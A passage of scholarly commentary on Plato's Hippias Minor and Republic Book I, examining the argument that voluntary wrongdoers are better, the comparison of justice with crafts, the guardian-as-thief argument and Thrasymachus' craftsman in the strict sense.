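Step 8 is harder to accept because of what it implies about bad souls. If they do injustice only involuntarily, then a burglar who knows that the silver isn't his must have a good soul. The problem starts in step 6, where Socrates explains voluntary wrongdoing by power and craft without mentioning what the person wishes. Hannan takes power and know-how to be the two components of voluntary action here. Guthrie objected that Socrates confuses being able and willing to do a thing with merely being able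 to do it. The burglar is willing, but he needs very little expertise in justice to know that he is stealing.

### Better at what?

Critics have most often objected that "good" changes its meaning. Rosamond Kent Sprague found the main fallacy in the move from having the power to do evil, to being powerful, to being morally better. R. G. Hoerber thought Socrates confused two Greek words for "better", *ameinōn* and *beltiōn*, of which only *beltiōn* has moral overtones. Weiss easily answers Hoerber by pointing out that Socrates also uses *beltiōn* of tools. Sprague's objection is more serious, though she didn't think Plato had made a mistake. According to Pottenger's *The Sage and the Sophist* (1995), she held that Socrates uses "good" and "voluntary" ambiguously to make readers ask what the words mean. Stefou lists George Klosko and Jane Zembaty among others who find equivocation in the dialogue,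 and Michael O'Brien and Weiss among those who don't.

Sprague complained that Socrates never says what the good man is good at, apart from being a man. Weiss replies that Socrates does say the good man is good at justice. On her reading, "good" in the conclusion means skilled at justice, just as it earlier meant skilled at running, and never takes on a separate moral sense. Hannan likewise takes "better" to mean better in some particular domain throughout. The conclusion is then that whoever does injustice voluntarily is better at justice than whoever does it involuntarily.

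This reply clears Socrates of the fallacy, but it leaves a difficulty at step 9. Weiss herself notes that he moves from the soul to the person who has it only in the case of justice. He never says that someone with a good soul for archery is a good man. If "good man" in step 10 just means "person skilled at justice", Hippias can accept the conclusion and still refuse to trust or admire the man it describes. If it means a man who deserves trust, Socrates has not shown that skill is enough. A champion who deliberately loses every race for a year may still be the best runner in the city, but hardly anyone would call a judge who sells every verdict for a year the most just man in the city, even if he knew more about justice than anyone else.

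*Being Good at Being Bad* denies that Socrates relies uncritically on the comparison with crafts. It argues that he has found something common to every activity with standards of success, and that his ethics centres on having a power, whether or not one exercises it. If so, a corrupt judge keeps his excellence even while he takes a bribe. Although it is natural enough to say that a runner who runs slowly on purpose keeps his excellence, it would be very odd to say the same of the judge's justice.

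The oddity may come from how justice relates to other skills. A runner who loses on purpose has a reason from outside running. Hannan imagines that someone has bribed her, or that she is playing an elaborate joke. She can't learn from running whether to take the bribe. If justice is just another skill, a person could have it and set it aside for money. But people usually expect a just person's justice to determine whether she takes the bribe. Justice would then govern the use of the other skills, and Socrates could not simply infer what it is like from skills that need something else to govern them. In the *Euthydemus*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, he looks for a "kingly" craft that would direct the use of all the others, but he can't say what knowledge it would give.

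## Whether Socrates accepts the conclusion

Hippias says he cannot agree with the conclusion, and Socrates answers, "Nor I with myself." Socrates explains that the conclusion seems "at the moment" to follow from what they have said, but that he goes "astray, up and down" on these matters. He adds that it is a terrible thing for ordinary men if the wise go astray too. The dialogue ends with Socrates backing away from his own conclusion without saying which step of the argument he would give up.

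Scholars disagree about whether Socrates accepts the conclusion. Some think he wants to discredit a premise, others that he accepts the conclusion because it turns out to be harmless, and a few that he accepts it without that qualification. The superiority thesis holds that someone who does wrong voluntarily is better than someone who does it involuntarily. Scholars on all sides have to explain why Socrates states this thesis as his own opinion but also says he wavers about it.

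### Socrates' wavering

Socrates describes his wavering most fully when Hippias first protests (372d–e). After saying that people who do wrong voluntarily are better than those who do it involuntarily, he adds, "Sometimes, however, the opposite of this seems to me to be the case," and attributes this to his ignorance. He begs Hippias to cure his soul, but not with a long speech, which he says he couldn't follow.

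Some of this is teasing, since Socrates can hardly expect Hippias to cure anyone. But if he only wanted to embarrass Hippias, he would have no reason to weaken his own side by admitting that he sometimes agrees with him. It is also unusual for Socrates to say that he wavers (*planasthai*, "to wander" or "waver"). Hannan finds him describing himself this way only here and once in the *Hippias Major*. Elsewhere Plato often uses the verb of people who lack knowledge. In the *Alcibiades I*, for example, Alcibiades wavers about justice because he doesn't realise that he is ignorant of it.

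Hannan thinks a person wavers when two opposed claims both seem true to him. He can stop if he discovers that one of them is false, or that they don't really conflict. In a 2017 article that she discusses, Russell Jones and Ravi Sharma expected Socrates to discard Hippias' claim. They thought he lacked only a broader theory of voluntary action, and wasn't prepared to call common practice misguided without one. Hannan replies that Socrates wouldn't waver if he merely needed help in rejecting Hippias' view. She thinks he is drawn to it and wants to find out what is right in it.

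Sharma has since revised his account. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, his 2025 commentary holds that Socrates never thinks his own view wrong and is only uneasy at times because it clashes with the ordinary use of "voluntary". This seems weaker than what Socrates says, since he admits that the opposite sometimes seems true to him and attributes this to ignorance. If the word's ordinary use were the only problem, he could have distinguished two senses of it. He does something similar in the *Euthydemus* when he shows a boy that two sophists have trapped him by ignoring verbal distinctions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

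### Giving up a premise

A valid argument with an absurd conclusion has at least one false premise, and many readers have thought Plato wanted them to find it. They usually suspect the premise that justice is a kind of craft. In his survey of earlier scholarship in *Interpretation* (1995), Pottenger reports Shorey's view that Plato used the fallacies consciously, to show that we must distinguish virtue from the arts and sciences. Otherwise we would have to say that the voluntary wrongdoer is the better man. Hippias' behaviour fits this reading well, since he accepts every case from running to medicine and stops agreeing only when Socrates reaches his own soul.

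However, an absurd conclusion doesn't show which premise is false. A reader could deny that justice is knowledge, but could equally deny that the wiser soul has more power to do shameful things, or that having more power makes a soul better. Hannan adds that Socrates, not Hippias, proposes that justice is a power, knowledge or both. If Plato had wanted to refute this proposal, he would more naturally have given it to Hippias. The philosopher A. E. Taylor, whom Pottenger also reports, thought it would be odd for Socrates to use one of his favourite methods, arguing from the arts, to overturn the doctrine he holds in other dialogues, that virtue is knowledge.

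Socrates may not be committed to the conclusion. Paul Woodruff argues in his Stanford Encyclopedia entry on Plato's shorter ethical works that it follows from premises Hippias supports, but not from what Socrates says in other works. When Hippias accuses Odysseus of lying, he assumes that people can go wrong voluntarily, which Socrates denies elsewhere. The argument also treats good conduct as a teachable craft. Socrates doubts that anyone can teach it, but Hippias boasts early in the dialogue that he teaches good manners and charges for it.

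Weiss went further in *The Socratic Paradox and Its Enemies* (2006). According to Hannan, she holds that Socrates uses both the Socratic denial and the claim that virtue is knowledge to attack the sophists, and that we should remain agnostic about whether he believes either.

The rules of Socratic questioning support the reading that Socrates only wants to show what Hippias is committed to, since the partner answers for himself and must accept what follows from his answers. This reading also fits the ending, where Hippias has no help to offer despite his great reputation for wisdom. But at 372d Socrates gives his own opinion instead of asking a question, and he does so before Hippias has agreed to any of the examples about runners, tools and souls. He also had no need to say that he can't agree with himself if he were only examining Hippias's commitments.

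### "If there be such a man"

Taylor preferred to take Socrates at his word, and he read the condition "if there be such a man" (376b) as a reference to Socrates' denial that anyone does wrong voluntarily. On this reading there is no such man, and the paradox disappears. Lampert lists Shorey, Sprague and R. E. Allen among the many scholars who read the condition the same way. A reader can hold this view and still think, as Shorey did, that Plato wanted to separate virtue from the crafts.

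Socrates seems to mean that a person who did injustice voluntarily, if he existed, would be good. This is stronger than the claim that everyone who does injustice voluntarily is good, which is true if nobody does so, because there can be no counterexample. But then it is equally true that everyone who does injustice voluntarily is wicked, so the weaker claim gives nobody a reason to prefer it to what Hippias believes. To support the stronger claim, Socrates needs the argument about power and knowledge, and the condition that such a person exists doesn't help readers who dislike the conclusion.

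It is also unclear how much doubt the condition expresses. A moment earlier, Socrates concludes that it is "in the nature of the good man to do injustice voluntarily", with a similar condition, "if the good man has a good soul". Nobody doubts that, and Hippias replies that surely he has. So Socrates can attach an "if" to something he takes for granted. Still, Hippias doesn't confirm that some people voluntarily do injustice, and Plato may have left that for the reader to notice. Woodruff, who quotes the condition, thinks Socrates gives "no direct hints" about how to avoid the conclusion. That seems fair, because a reader can recognize this hint only by remembering other dialogues.

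Balaban's *The moral intellectualism of Plato’s Socrates* defends a bolder version, treating the superiority thesis and the Socratic denial as two connected doctrines that Socrates seriously holds. On this account, people either know or don't know, and no one is a liar. The ignorant cannot lie, and desires or emotions are unlikely to mislead the wise. Stefou also argues that the conclusion agrees with what Socrates says in Plato's other works. The two doctrines are consistent, but the claim that the ignorant cannot lie is hard to accept, since a man with a false belief can still try to deceive people by contradicting it.

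Taylor's reading doesn't explain why nobody would use a power to do injustice. Jones and Sharma supply a reason. Set out in steps, it is roughly this:

1. The expert in justice can do injustice whenever she wishes.
2. Nobody can promote her own interests by acting unjustly.
3. The expert knows this, and she does not wish to act against her own interests.
4. So she never wishes to do injustice, and never does it.

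Socrates can then accept the superiority thesis without praising any actual criminal. The good person is best able to do wrong but never wants to. Sharma keeps this answer in his 2025 commentary. He thinks Socrates leaves it for his followers to work out, and he believes they are the people who stayed behind after Hippias' lecture. Eudicus does say in the opening lines that those who remain have the best claim to share in philosophical discussion.

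Hannan objects that Plato gives no sign in the *Hippias Minor* of thinking along these lines. Culverhouse sees more of a sign. According to VoegelinView, he argues that the last arguments appeal to the view that people generally don't want to act against their own interests. Hippias comes closest to saying so when he agrees that we should wish our own soul to be in the best possible condition, but neither speaker says that injustice would frustrate this wish. Culverhouse thinks Socrates has not yet reached his position in the *Gorgias*, where he holds that the unjust person lacks power because he does what he doesn't want. Culverhouse therefore finds Socrates both sincere and insincere in his wavering, but sincere at least in thinking that expertise can fail us as a guide to morality.

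This solution has a more general difficulty. The expert in steps 1 to 4 is safe because she knows what is good for her, much as a runner's reason for refusing a bribe comes from outside running. If that knowledge is part of justice, then justice differs crucially from running and medicine, which don't include it. If it isn't, someone could be an expert in justice without it, and we would have no reason to trust him.

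### A reason to adopt the denial

Taylor assumes that Socrates already believes no one does wrong voluntarily, as do Jones and Sharma. Hannan thinks he does not yet hold this view when he meets Hippias, and that the puzzle gives him a reason to adopt it.

Hannan thinks the two men's claims conflict only when Socrates applies the superiority thesis to justice. If nobody does injustice voluntarily, he can apply it there without ranking a real villain above someone who made a mistake. Denying that anyone does injustice voluntarily doesn't contradict the superiority thesis, so it can't be a reason for rejecting it. Hannan also doesn't think Socrates has reduced anything to absurdity, because he hasn't reached an impossible conclusion.

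She cites Socrates' trial speech as evidence that he had not always believed the denial. In the *Apology* (25e–26a) he says that either he doesn't corrupt the young or he does so involuntarily, and that the law leaves involuntary offenders to private instruction instead of bringing them to court. If he had already thought all wrongdoing was involuntary, he could have said that the courts had no offenders to try. Yet the Stanford entry cites the same lines as a statement of the denial. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith, whose work Hannan discusses, offer a way to reconcile the two readings. They suggest that one action may be involuntary because it harms the person who does it, and voluntary because it harms someone else.

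Hannan also cites the *Crito* (49a), where Socrates asks whether one must never do wrong voluntarily. She compares asking this of someone who can't do wrong voluntarily to telling people never to bench-press a Boeing 737. She allows that Socrates may be using terms Crito would accept. These passages make it reasonable to doubt that Socrates already denied that anyone does wrong voluntarily before he talked with Hippias, but they don't show that he came to this view during that conversation.

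Her solution also does less for Hippias than she suggests. He wants to treat voluntary wrongdoers more harshly than involuntary ones, but if no one does wrong voluntarily, all wrongdoers are involuntary. She can still grade them by how serious their ignorance is, as in her example of the unpaid restaurant bill. Hippias could therefore still punish some wrongdoers more heavily, but not on the ground that they acted voluntarily.

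The denial needs support, and Hannan thinks Socrates must find it in knowledge. A power to do right is equally a power to do wrong, so power can't explain why no one uses it unjustly. If justice is a power, knowledge or both, the explanation must be knowledge. Hannan notes that at 375d–376a Socrates uses *epistēmē*, "knowledge", to say what justice is, but no longer mentions it when he says that a soul would do shameful things voluntarily through power and *technē*, "craft". She infers that he is uncomfortable with the idea that knowledge could produce injustice, and that Plato has begun to look for a stronger kind of knowledge than any craft provides.

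The change of noun from "knowledge" to "craft" is weak support for Hannan's reading. Immediately after mentioning power and craft, Socrates says that "either one or both of them" belong to justice. He is plainly referring back to his earlier statement that justice is a power, knowledge or both, and the step works only if "craft" here means the same as "knowledge" there. He also spoke of "arts and sciences" together when discussing musicians a page earlier. Hannan's broader point, that ordinary craft knowledge can't keep a just person from choosing injustice, doesn't depend on the wording, but the dialogue doesn't describe any knowledge that could prevent that choice.

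### Accepting it as it stands

Agnes Callard argues in *Being Good at Being Bad* that Socrates cares more about having a power than about exercising it. If so, he can accept the conclusion without denying that anyone uses the power of justice to do wrong. She calls his ethics one of virtue "rather than an ethics of virtue activation". The text gives her reading some good support. From the example of the feet onwards, Socrates asks what Hippias would choose to possess, and he defines power so that a man has it even when he isn't using it.

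If the superiority thesis holds for every activity, as Callard thinks, it is hard to see why Socrates should waver over justice and not over running. Socrates also cares a great deal about use in other dialogues. In the *Euthydemus* (280b–e) he argues that good things don't benefit people who merely possess them, just as a carpenter gains nothing from tools and timber if he never builds. In the *Crito* his most basic principle, that one must never do wrong, is about actions.

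Lampert thinks Socrates accepts the conclusion and has reason not to say so openly. He observes that Socrates uses the verb "wander" four times in his last speech and that the corresponding noun ends the dialogue. He suggests that Plato may be pointing to Odysseus, the most famous wanderer, as the good man who does wrong voluntarily. Mary Whitlock Blundell considered this possibility and rejected it because she thinks Odysseus doesn't really know what he is doing.

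Lampert also cites a scene in the *Euthydemus* (297a). Two sophists have "proved" that Socrates knows everything, and he asks how he can say he knows that good men are unjust. One sophist replies that Socrates doesn't know this, which ruins their argument, and blushes. Lampert takes Socrates to know that good men are unjust but to think it unfit to say. A simpler explanation is that Socrates chose an obvious falsehood. Nobody can know what is false, so the example refutes the claim that he knows everything, which it couldn't do if he thought it true.

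### Crito, the Republic and Xenophon

If Socrates seriously held the superiority thesis, we would expect to find it outside the *Hippias Minor*. The nearest parallel in Plato is Socrates' wish in the *Crito* (44d) that the majority could do the greatest evils. The greatest evil here is making a man foolish, and the greatest good is making him wise. Hannan notes that Socrates doesn't use the words "voluntary" and "involuntary" there. He also wants the majority to have this power for the good they could do with it. He doesn't say that people who used it to make others foolish would be better than people who did so by accident.

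A passage in Book VII of the *Republic* (535d–e) bears more directly on the dispute with Hippias. Socrates is choosing which young people should study philosophy and later rule the city. He says a soul is crippled with regard to truth if it hates voluntary falsehood, in itself and in others, but puts up with involuntary falsehood and isn't upset when someone exposes its ignorance, in which it wallows like a pig. Hippias thinks an unintended falsehood deserves forgiveness, and here Socrates treats that tolerance as a serious defect. In Book II (382a–c) he had already called ignorance in the soul the true falsehood and a spoken lie only a copy of it.

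These pages show that Socrates' low opinion of involuntary error in the *Hippias Minor* was serious. They lend less support to the superiority thesis, because he blames the crippled soul for hating only deliberate lies. A healthy soul would presumably hate involuntary falsehoods too, and he doesn't say whether the deliberate liar or the person who speaks falsely by mistake is the better person.

The closest parallel is in the *Memorabilia*, a collection of conversations by Xenophon, a soldier and historian who had known Socrates. In 4.2, Socrates questions Euthydemus, a young man who thinks himself wiser than his contemporaries. Socrates has him sort actions into just and unjust, then raises cases that don't fit the list, such as a father who tricks a sick child into taking medicine. He then asks whether a man who harms his friends by deceiving them is more unjust if he does so voluntarily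 or involuntarily (4.2.19). Euthydemus says he no longer trusts his own answers, but chooses the voluntary deceiver.

Socrates then asks whether there is a knowledge of justice as there is of letters, and Euthydemus says there is (4.2.20). Euthydemus agrees that a person who writes incorrectly on purpose is more literate than one who does so by mistake, because the first could write correctly whenever he wished. He also agrees that the deliberate deceiver knows what is just and the involuntary one doesn't, and that whoever knows what is just is more just than whoever doesn't. This contradicts the answer he gave a moment earlier, and he says he doesn't know how he came to say it.

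According to the Bryn Mawr reviewer, Sharma finds a similar puzzle and a hint of a similar solution in the two works, and thinks neither author simply copied the other. If so, the argument probably circulated among the followers of Socrates, and may go back to Socrates himself. But Xenophon's Socrates uses it on Euthydemus, a conceited young man, which fits Woodruff's and Weiss's interpretation at least as well as Sharma's. He also reaches a narrower conclusion than Plato's Socrates, getting Euthydemus to say that the deliberate deceiver is *more just* but never that he is the good man.

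The parallels therefore support Socrates' belief that deliberate error shows an ability that accidental error doesn't, and his low opinion of ignorance. None of them supports the further step from ability to goodness. Hippias refuses to accept that step, and Socrates says he can't agree with himself about it. Socrates most likely accepts the claim about ability and really is unsure about the step to goodness.

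Xenophon, unlike Plato, describes what happens afterward. Euthydemus goes home in despair but later becomes a regular companion of Socrates, who stops confusing him and explains as plainly as he can what he thinks a man ought to know (4.2.40). Xenophon doesn't report that Socrates ever explained the puzzle about letters.

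## The clever guardian as the clever thief

Socrates reaches a similar result in *Republic* I without asking whether anyone does wrong voluntarily. Simonides' rule is that justice is rendering to each his due, and Socrates asks Polemarchus to spell it out as he would for a craft (332c–d). Medicine gives drugs, food and drink to bodies, and cookery gives seasoning to meat. Polemarchus answers that, if they are to follow these examples, justice gives benefits to friends and harms to enemies. He is now treating justice as a craft, though Socrates never asked him whether it is one.

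Few Athenians would have objected to the rule, but McAleer points out in *Fathers and Sons* that most of the people one meets in a day are neither friends nor enemies, so the rule gives no guidance about strangers.

### What the other crafts leave over

Socrates asks who is best able to help friends and harm enemies when they are ill. Polemarchus names the doctor, and the pilot for those at sea. Both men therefore assume that a craft can harm as well as help. But it is harder to find a use for the just man. Polemarchus suggests that he is useful in war as an ally, and in peace for contracts and partnerships. Socrates replies that a draughts player makes a better partner at draughts, a builder at laying bricks and a harpist at playing the harp. Polemarchus narrows his answer to partnerships about money, but people who are buying a horse together want someone who knows horses. That leaves only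 the safekeeping of deposited money. Justice is then useful for money, as for a scythe, a shield or a lyre, only while nobody is using it. Socrates concludes that justice can't be worth much (333e).

The answer about deposits is less feeble than Socrates makes it sound. Shorey notes that because banks were rare in antiquity, returning a deposit was the typical example of just conduct. Socrates' argument is weaker where he eliminates the other uses of justice. He keeps asking whether one would choose the just man or the expert, as if nobody could be both. McAleer calls this a false dilemma, since he wants an opponent at draughts who plays well and doesn't cheat.

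### Boxing, disease, an army and money

Socrates then gets Polemarchus to agree that the man who is cleverest at landing a blow, in boxing or any other fight, is also cleverest at guarding against one (333e–334b). He adds that whoever is clever at guarding against disease is also cleverest at giving it to someone unnoticed, and that a good guardian of an army is the same man who can steal the enemy's plans. Socrates generalizes that a clever guardian of anything is also a clever thief of it. Since the just man is clever at guarding money, he is also clever at stealing it, and so turns out to be a kind of thief.

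Greeks used the verb "to steal" of surprising an enemy, much as English speakers talk of stealing a march, so the military case sounds more like theft in Greek than it is. In Xenophon's *Memorabilia* (3.1.6), Socrates lists skill at guarding and at stealing among the qualities a general needs.

Socrates suggests that Polemarchus learned this from Homer. Homer speaks warmly of Autolycus, Odysseus's maternal grandfather, and says that he surpassed everyone "in thievery and perjury" (*Odyssey* 19.395). Socrates concludes that, for Polemarchus, Homer and Simonides, justice is a kind of stealing, "for the benefit of friends and the harm of enemies".

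Because of that last phrase, the joke has a point even without the rule about guardians. In *Polemarchus*, Weiss (2025) asks whether a skill of justice wouldn't endorse thieving if thieving helps friends and harms enemies. Nothing in Polemarchus' definition forbids it. In *Appreciating Republic 1*, the opening chapter of the same book, she warns readers not to confuse funny with silly, and one of her examples is the just man as thief.

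### When a good guard would make a good thief

Socrates needs to argue from protecting to attacking, but he clearly does so only in the disease case. With the boxer he argues from striking to guarding, and he says of the commander only that the guard and the thief are the same man. The commander guards his own army and steals the enemy's plans, whereas the just man is supposed to be good at stealing the very money he guards. Shorey also notices a shift in the verb, which helps Socrates move between guarding a thing and guarding against a threat.

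Nawar (2021), in *Dynamic Modalities and Teleological Agency*, doesn't find the claim especially plausible even for fighting, since there have always been fighters who hit better than they defend. He adds that many crafts have no obvious guarding counterpart. It is hard to say what a shoemaker, a horse trainer or someone doing sums would guard against.

Socrates' rule works best where the protector has to understand how an attack succeeds. In McAleer's example, someone who knows a computer network's weak spots can either patch them or break in through them. Medicine can be similar. Many ancient writers thought that health depended on keeping the body at the right temperature, and Nawar suggests that a doctor who believed this would need to be able to both cool and warm patients. The doctor who can bring down a fever could therefore also chill a healthy man. Aristotle later gave a more general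 explanation of why medicine can both heal and harm.

The rule fails in other cases. A mason who can build a wall that nobody can break through may be unable to break through anyone else's. A watchman who stays awake and shouts when he sees a stranger may protect a warehouse well without knowing how to pick its lock. Someone who boils the drinking water only because her mother did keeps her children healthy without knowing how to infect anybody. Even a guard who understands exactly how burglars work may lack the quick hands or the nerve to commit a burglary.

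Money on deposit is an unusual case because the keeper can steal it without being clever. He already has it and only has to refuse to give it back. The depositor wants him to keep burglars out, which may take skill, and not to take the money himself, which takes honesty. A dishonest locksmith might be the best person at keeping burglars out, but few people would leave their savings with him. Polemarchus presumably recommended the just man for his honesty, but Socrates argues as if the reason were his skill.

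The worry about guardians returns later in the *Republic*. Suzanne (1996) counts seven forms of the Greek word for guarding between 333d and 334a, and connects them with the guardians of the ideal city. In Book III (416a–b) Socrates fears that the city's armed protectors may turn on the citizens, like sheepdogs behaving as wolves. To prevent this he relies on their education and a ban on private property, not on making them more skilful.

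### Stealing well and running badly

In the *Hippias Minor*, a runner who runs slowly on purpose is still running, but badly. A guardian who steals is doing something other than guarding, and may do it very well. The guard most like the slow runner is one who leaves the door unlocked on purpose. Nearly anyone who can guard well could do that, because he knows what good guarding requires and can simply leave it out. To be a good thief, he has to know another job. The wall and the watchman are therefore counterexamples to the argument in the *Republic*, but they don't affect the argument about runners.

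Both dialogues discuss medicine but describe it differently. The doctor in the *Hippias Minor* practises medicine badly on purpose, while the doctor in the *Republic* succeeds at something else, causing a disease without anyone noticing. The arithmetician is closer to the second doctor than to the runner because, on Nawar's reading of the arithmetic passage, true and false answers are contrary products.

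Socrates also claims less in the *Republic*. He tells Hippias that the voluntary wrongdoer is the better man, but he doesn't tell Polemarchus that one man is better than another. In both dialogues, though, he makes an unsafe inference from what a man can do to what he is. Being clever at stealing doesn't make someone a thief, just as being able to give a wrong total doesn't make him a liar. Polemarchus has an answer to this problem that Hippias lacks, because his definition of justice specifies whom the just man helps and whom he harms, and so gives the just man's skill a purpose. Socrates proposes to Hippias that justice is a power, knowledge or both, but doesn't say what it is for.

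### What Polemarchus could have refused

Polemarchus could have rejected the rule about guardians and thieves, or insisted that nobody is a thief until he steals. With either reply, he would still have to accept that justice is useful only for money lying idle. McAleer thinks he should instead have denied the earlier assumption that justice is a craft. The absurd results follow from that assumption together with Polemarchus' definition of justice, so he can drop the assumption and keep the definition. McAleer also argues independently that justice is not a craft, because a craft is good only if its owner uses it well, whereas having justice in itself makes a person morally better.

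*Republic Book one on the Nature of Justice* supplies the answer Polemarchus should have given. People can use their knowledge to help or to harm, and the just man is the one who *chooses* to use his craft to help his friends or harm his enemies. On this account, a just doctor heals his friends and a just pilot brings them home, and justice needs no field of its own alongside medicine and navigation. The capacity for opposites belongs to those crafts, and justice lies in how a person uses them. Polemarchus would still have to defend harming enemies, but he would no longer have to call justice a skill at guarding.

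Weiss thinks the comparison with crafts is fair to Polemarchus, because his just man needs expertise to hand out benefits and harms correctly. She is right that good intentions aren't enough, since a man can ruin a friend by lending him money to gamble with. But this shows only that the just man must know something, not that he has a craft with its own subject matter. Polemarchus's search for such a subject led him to confine justice to the safekeeping of idle money. As Shorey points out, justice has to be as definite as the particular arts and yet apply to everything, and no definition of a virtue in Plato's minor dialogues manages both.

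Scholars disagree about whether Plato wanted readers to reject the comparison. Terence Irwin, whom Weiss discusses in *Appreciating Republic 1*, thinks Plato made it so prominent in Book I to expose the weaknesses of Socrates' views on justice. Weiss answers that Socrates still uses crafts to explain things in Book X, although there he compares them with poetry.

### Why the just harm no one

Polemarchus holds on to his definition, and Socrates attacks it differently. People misjudge one another, so a man may have bad friends and good enemies, and the rule would then have him harm people who have done no wrong. Polemarchus repairs it by saying that a friend must both seem good and be good. Socrates now asks whether a good man should harm anybody at all (335b–e):

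1. Harming horses makes them worse in the excellence of horses, and harming dogs makes them worse in the excellence of dogs.
2. So harming human beings makes them worse in human excellence.
3. Justice is human excellence.
4. So harming people makes them more unjust.
5. Musicians cannot by music make people unmusical, and horsemen cannot by horsemanship make people bad with horses.
6. So the just cannot by justice make people unjust.
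7. It is not the function of heat to chill or of dryness to moisten, and likewise it is not the function of the good to harm.
8. The just man is good, so it is not his function to harm a friend or anyone else.

This time Polemarchus gives up his definition and offers to fight on Socrates' side. He might first have asked what "harm" means. When he spoke of harming enemies, he presumably meant beating them in battle or taking their property, and a man can lose his property without becoming less just. Shorey observes that Socrates' conclusion follows at once if justice is the whole of human excellence, because then only making people less just really harms them. Polemarchus grants this large assumption in a few words. The assumption is also awkward in a discussion of thieves, because if harming people means making them less just, the argument doesn't rule out robbing them.

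Step 5 is hard to reconcile with what Socrates said about a page earlier. If the person who is cleverest at preventing disease is also cleverest at causing it, a music teacher who knows how to train an ear should also know how to spoil one, for example by teaching a beginner the wrong fingering and praising every false note. By the same reasoning, whoever knows how to make people just would be the greatest danger to the young. Socrates earlier compared justice with medicine, which can heal or harm, but now compares it with heat, which only warms.

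Socrates may not have believed the argument about the thief. Cross and Woozley, in *Plato's Republic*, think he drew out the absurd consequences of treating justice as a skill to show that it can't be one. He would then be free to reason differently afterwards. But he still relies on music and horsemanship in step 5, so he hasn't stopped comparing justice with crafts.

Weiss offers another solution. According to *Justice in Plato's Republic* (2026), a review of her book, she separates the ordinary justice of a person who acts justly from a craft of justice, the art of producing ordinary justice in others. If this craft exists to help friends and harm enemies, as Polemarchus thinks, it may well include stealing. Socrates then gives it a different purpose, making people more just, and an expert pursuing that purpose has no reason to corrupt anyone. This explains why the conclusion changes so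 quickly from one passage to the next, but not why someone who knew how to make people just couldn't use the same knowledge to make them worse.

The best reply to that objection relies on the words "by music" and "by justice". Discussing a later argument in Book I, Cross and Woozley compare the virtuous man, as Plato understands him, with a true musician who can't bring himself to play a wrong note deliberately. Playing it would be within his skill but "contrary to his art". Step 5 makes sense if Socrates has a similar distinction in mind. A teacher who deliberately spoils a pupil's ear uses what he learned from music, but he isn't teaching music, and a doctor who spreads a disease isn't practising medicine. Socrates can then say that an expert can produce either result but practises the craft only when producing one of them. Nawar mentions much the same possibility, that a craft may cover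 two opposites and still be directed towards one of them.

On this reading, the two passages are consistent, but Socrates has proved less than he needs. If the poisoner isn't practising medicine while he poisons, then a just man who harms an enemy isn't practising justice while he does it, and nothing yet prevents him from doing it. Cross and Woozley's musician doesn't play wrongly because he couldn't *bring himself* to. As they explain Plato's thesis that virtue is knowledge, a man who really knows what is good can't bring himself to do wrong either. But they call the thesis open to dispute, and plenty of competent musicians have played badly on purpose for a joke. To conclude that the just man harms nobody, Socrates has to assume that the just man always acts from justice, although a doctor doesn't always act from medicine. Socrates soon has to say more about what a craft aims at, when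 Thrasymachus appeals to the craftsman in the strict sense.

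## Whether a craft has an aim of its own

Thrasymachus first talks about craftsmen in the strict sense to escape a contradiction. He has said that justice is the advantage of the stronger, meaning the rulers of a city, who make laws to suit themselves. He also thinks that subjects act justly when they obey, and he admits that rulers sometimes make mistakes. If a ruler mistakenly orders something that harms his own interests, a subject who obeys acts both justly and unjustly. Cleitophon suggests avoiding this by defining justice as whatever the ruler *believes* to be to his advantage. Thrasymachus rejects the suggestion and instead withdraws his admission that rulers make mistakes. He says that a man who treats the sick wrongly is not a physician insofar as he makes that mistake, and that "no craftsman errs", because he goes wrong only when his knowledge fails (340d–e).

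Most commentators have dismissed this as a dodge. Nawar (2018), in *Thrasymachus’ Unerring Skill and the Arguments of Republic 1*, defends it by pointing to ancient medical writers who held much the same view. *On Places in Man*, a treatise in the Hippocratic collection, claims that medicine is already fully discovered and works whenever someone who knows it wishes to use it. Another treatise, *On the Art*, counts a doctor as successful if he gives the right orders, even when the patient doesn't recover. As Nawar reads him, Thrasymachus holds that anyone who has a craft at a given moment, and tries to do what it enables him to do, will succeed. If somebody knocks a skilled archer's arm and she drops her arrow, then on this view she did not have the skill at that moment. In the *Hippias Minor*, by contrast, Socrates allows that illness can stop a man from using a power he still has.

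Thrasymachus' rule doesn't cover deliberate mistakes. An arithmetician who gives a wrong total on purpose has done what she tried to do, and she still has her knowledge. If craftsmen never fail at what they attempt, then a doctor who decides to poison someone will never get the dose wrong. Unerring craft is therefore compatible with a capacity for opposites. Socrates, however, now adds a claim that seems to conflict with that capacity.

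### The doctor in the strict sense

Socrates asks whether the doctor in the strict sense is a moneymaker or a healer of the sick, and Thrasymachus answers that he is a healer (341c). Similarly, the pilot is a ruler of sailors, and sailing in the ship is not what makes him a pilot. Socrates then argues that the body needs medicine because it is defective, but medicine has no defect that another craft would have to repair. Medicine therefore serves the body's advantage and not its own. He concludes that no doctor, in so far as he is a doctor, seeks his own good, and that the same is true of rulers (342d–e).

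Many readers, including Cross and Woozley, have thought that Socrates generalises here from a couple of convenient examples. Nawar finds a more abstract argument:

1. Every craft provides something advantageous, either to itself or to its object.
2. Every craft is perfect.
3. A perfect craft provides nothing advantageous to itself, since nothing could improve it.
4. So every craft provides something advantageous to its object.

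Thrasymachus can hardly deny step 2 after insisting that craftsmen never err. Step 1 is much weaker. As Nawar points out, a craft might benefit someone who is neither its practitioner nor its object. Shoemaking benefits the people who wear the shoes, and it is unclear how it benefits the leather. Step 1 also assumes that crafts always provide an advantage, and Thrasymachus grants this without mentioning that medical knowledge can also be used to poison. Polemarchus had agreed a few pages earlier that the man who is best at guarding against disease is also best at causing it. If Socrates had reminded Thrasymachus of that, Thrasymachus could have asked why medicine should count as a craft of healing and not equally of causing illness.

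Given step 1, however, a trained doctor is not a doctor in the strict sense while he poisons someone, just as a pilot is not a pilot merely because he sails.

### The shepherd and his wages

Thrasymachus replies that Socrates can't tell the shepherd from the sheep. Shepherds fatten their flocks for their masters' good and their own, he says, and rulers think of their subjects in the same way (343b). He adds that the just man always loses by being just. The just man gets less when a partnership breaks up, pays more tax on the same property, and neglects his own affairs when he holds office. Thrasymachus says the happiest man is the tyrant, who takes everything at once and is called blessed for it.

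Socrates answers that Thrasymachus is no longer using "shepherd" in the strict sense. Thrasymachus is describing a shepherd who looks at the sheep like a guest waiting for dinner or a dealer planning a sale, but the shepherd's craft is concerned only with what is best for the sheep (345c–d).

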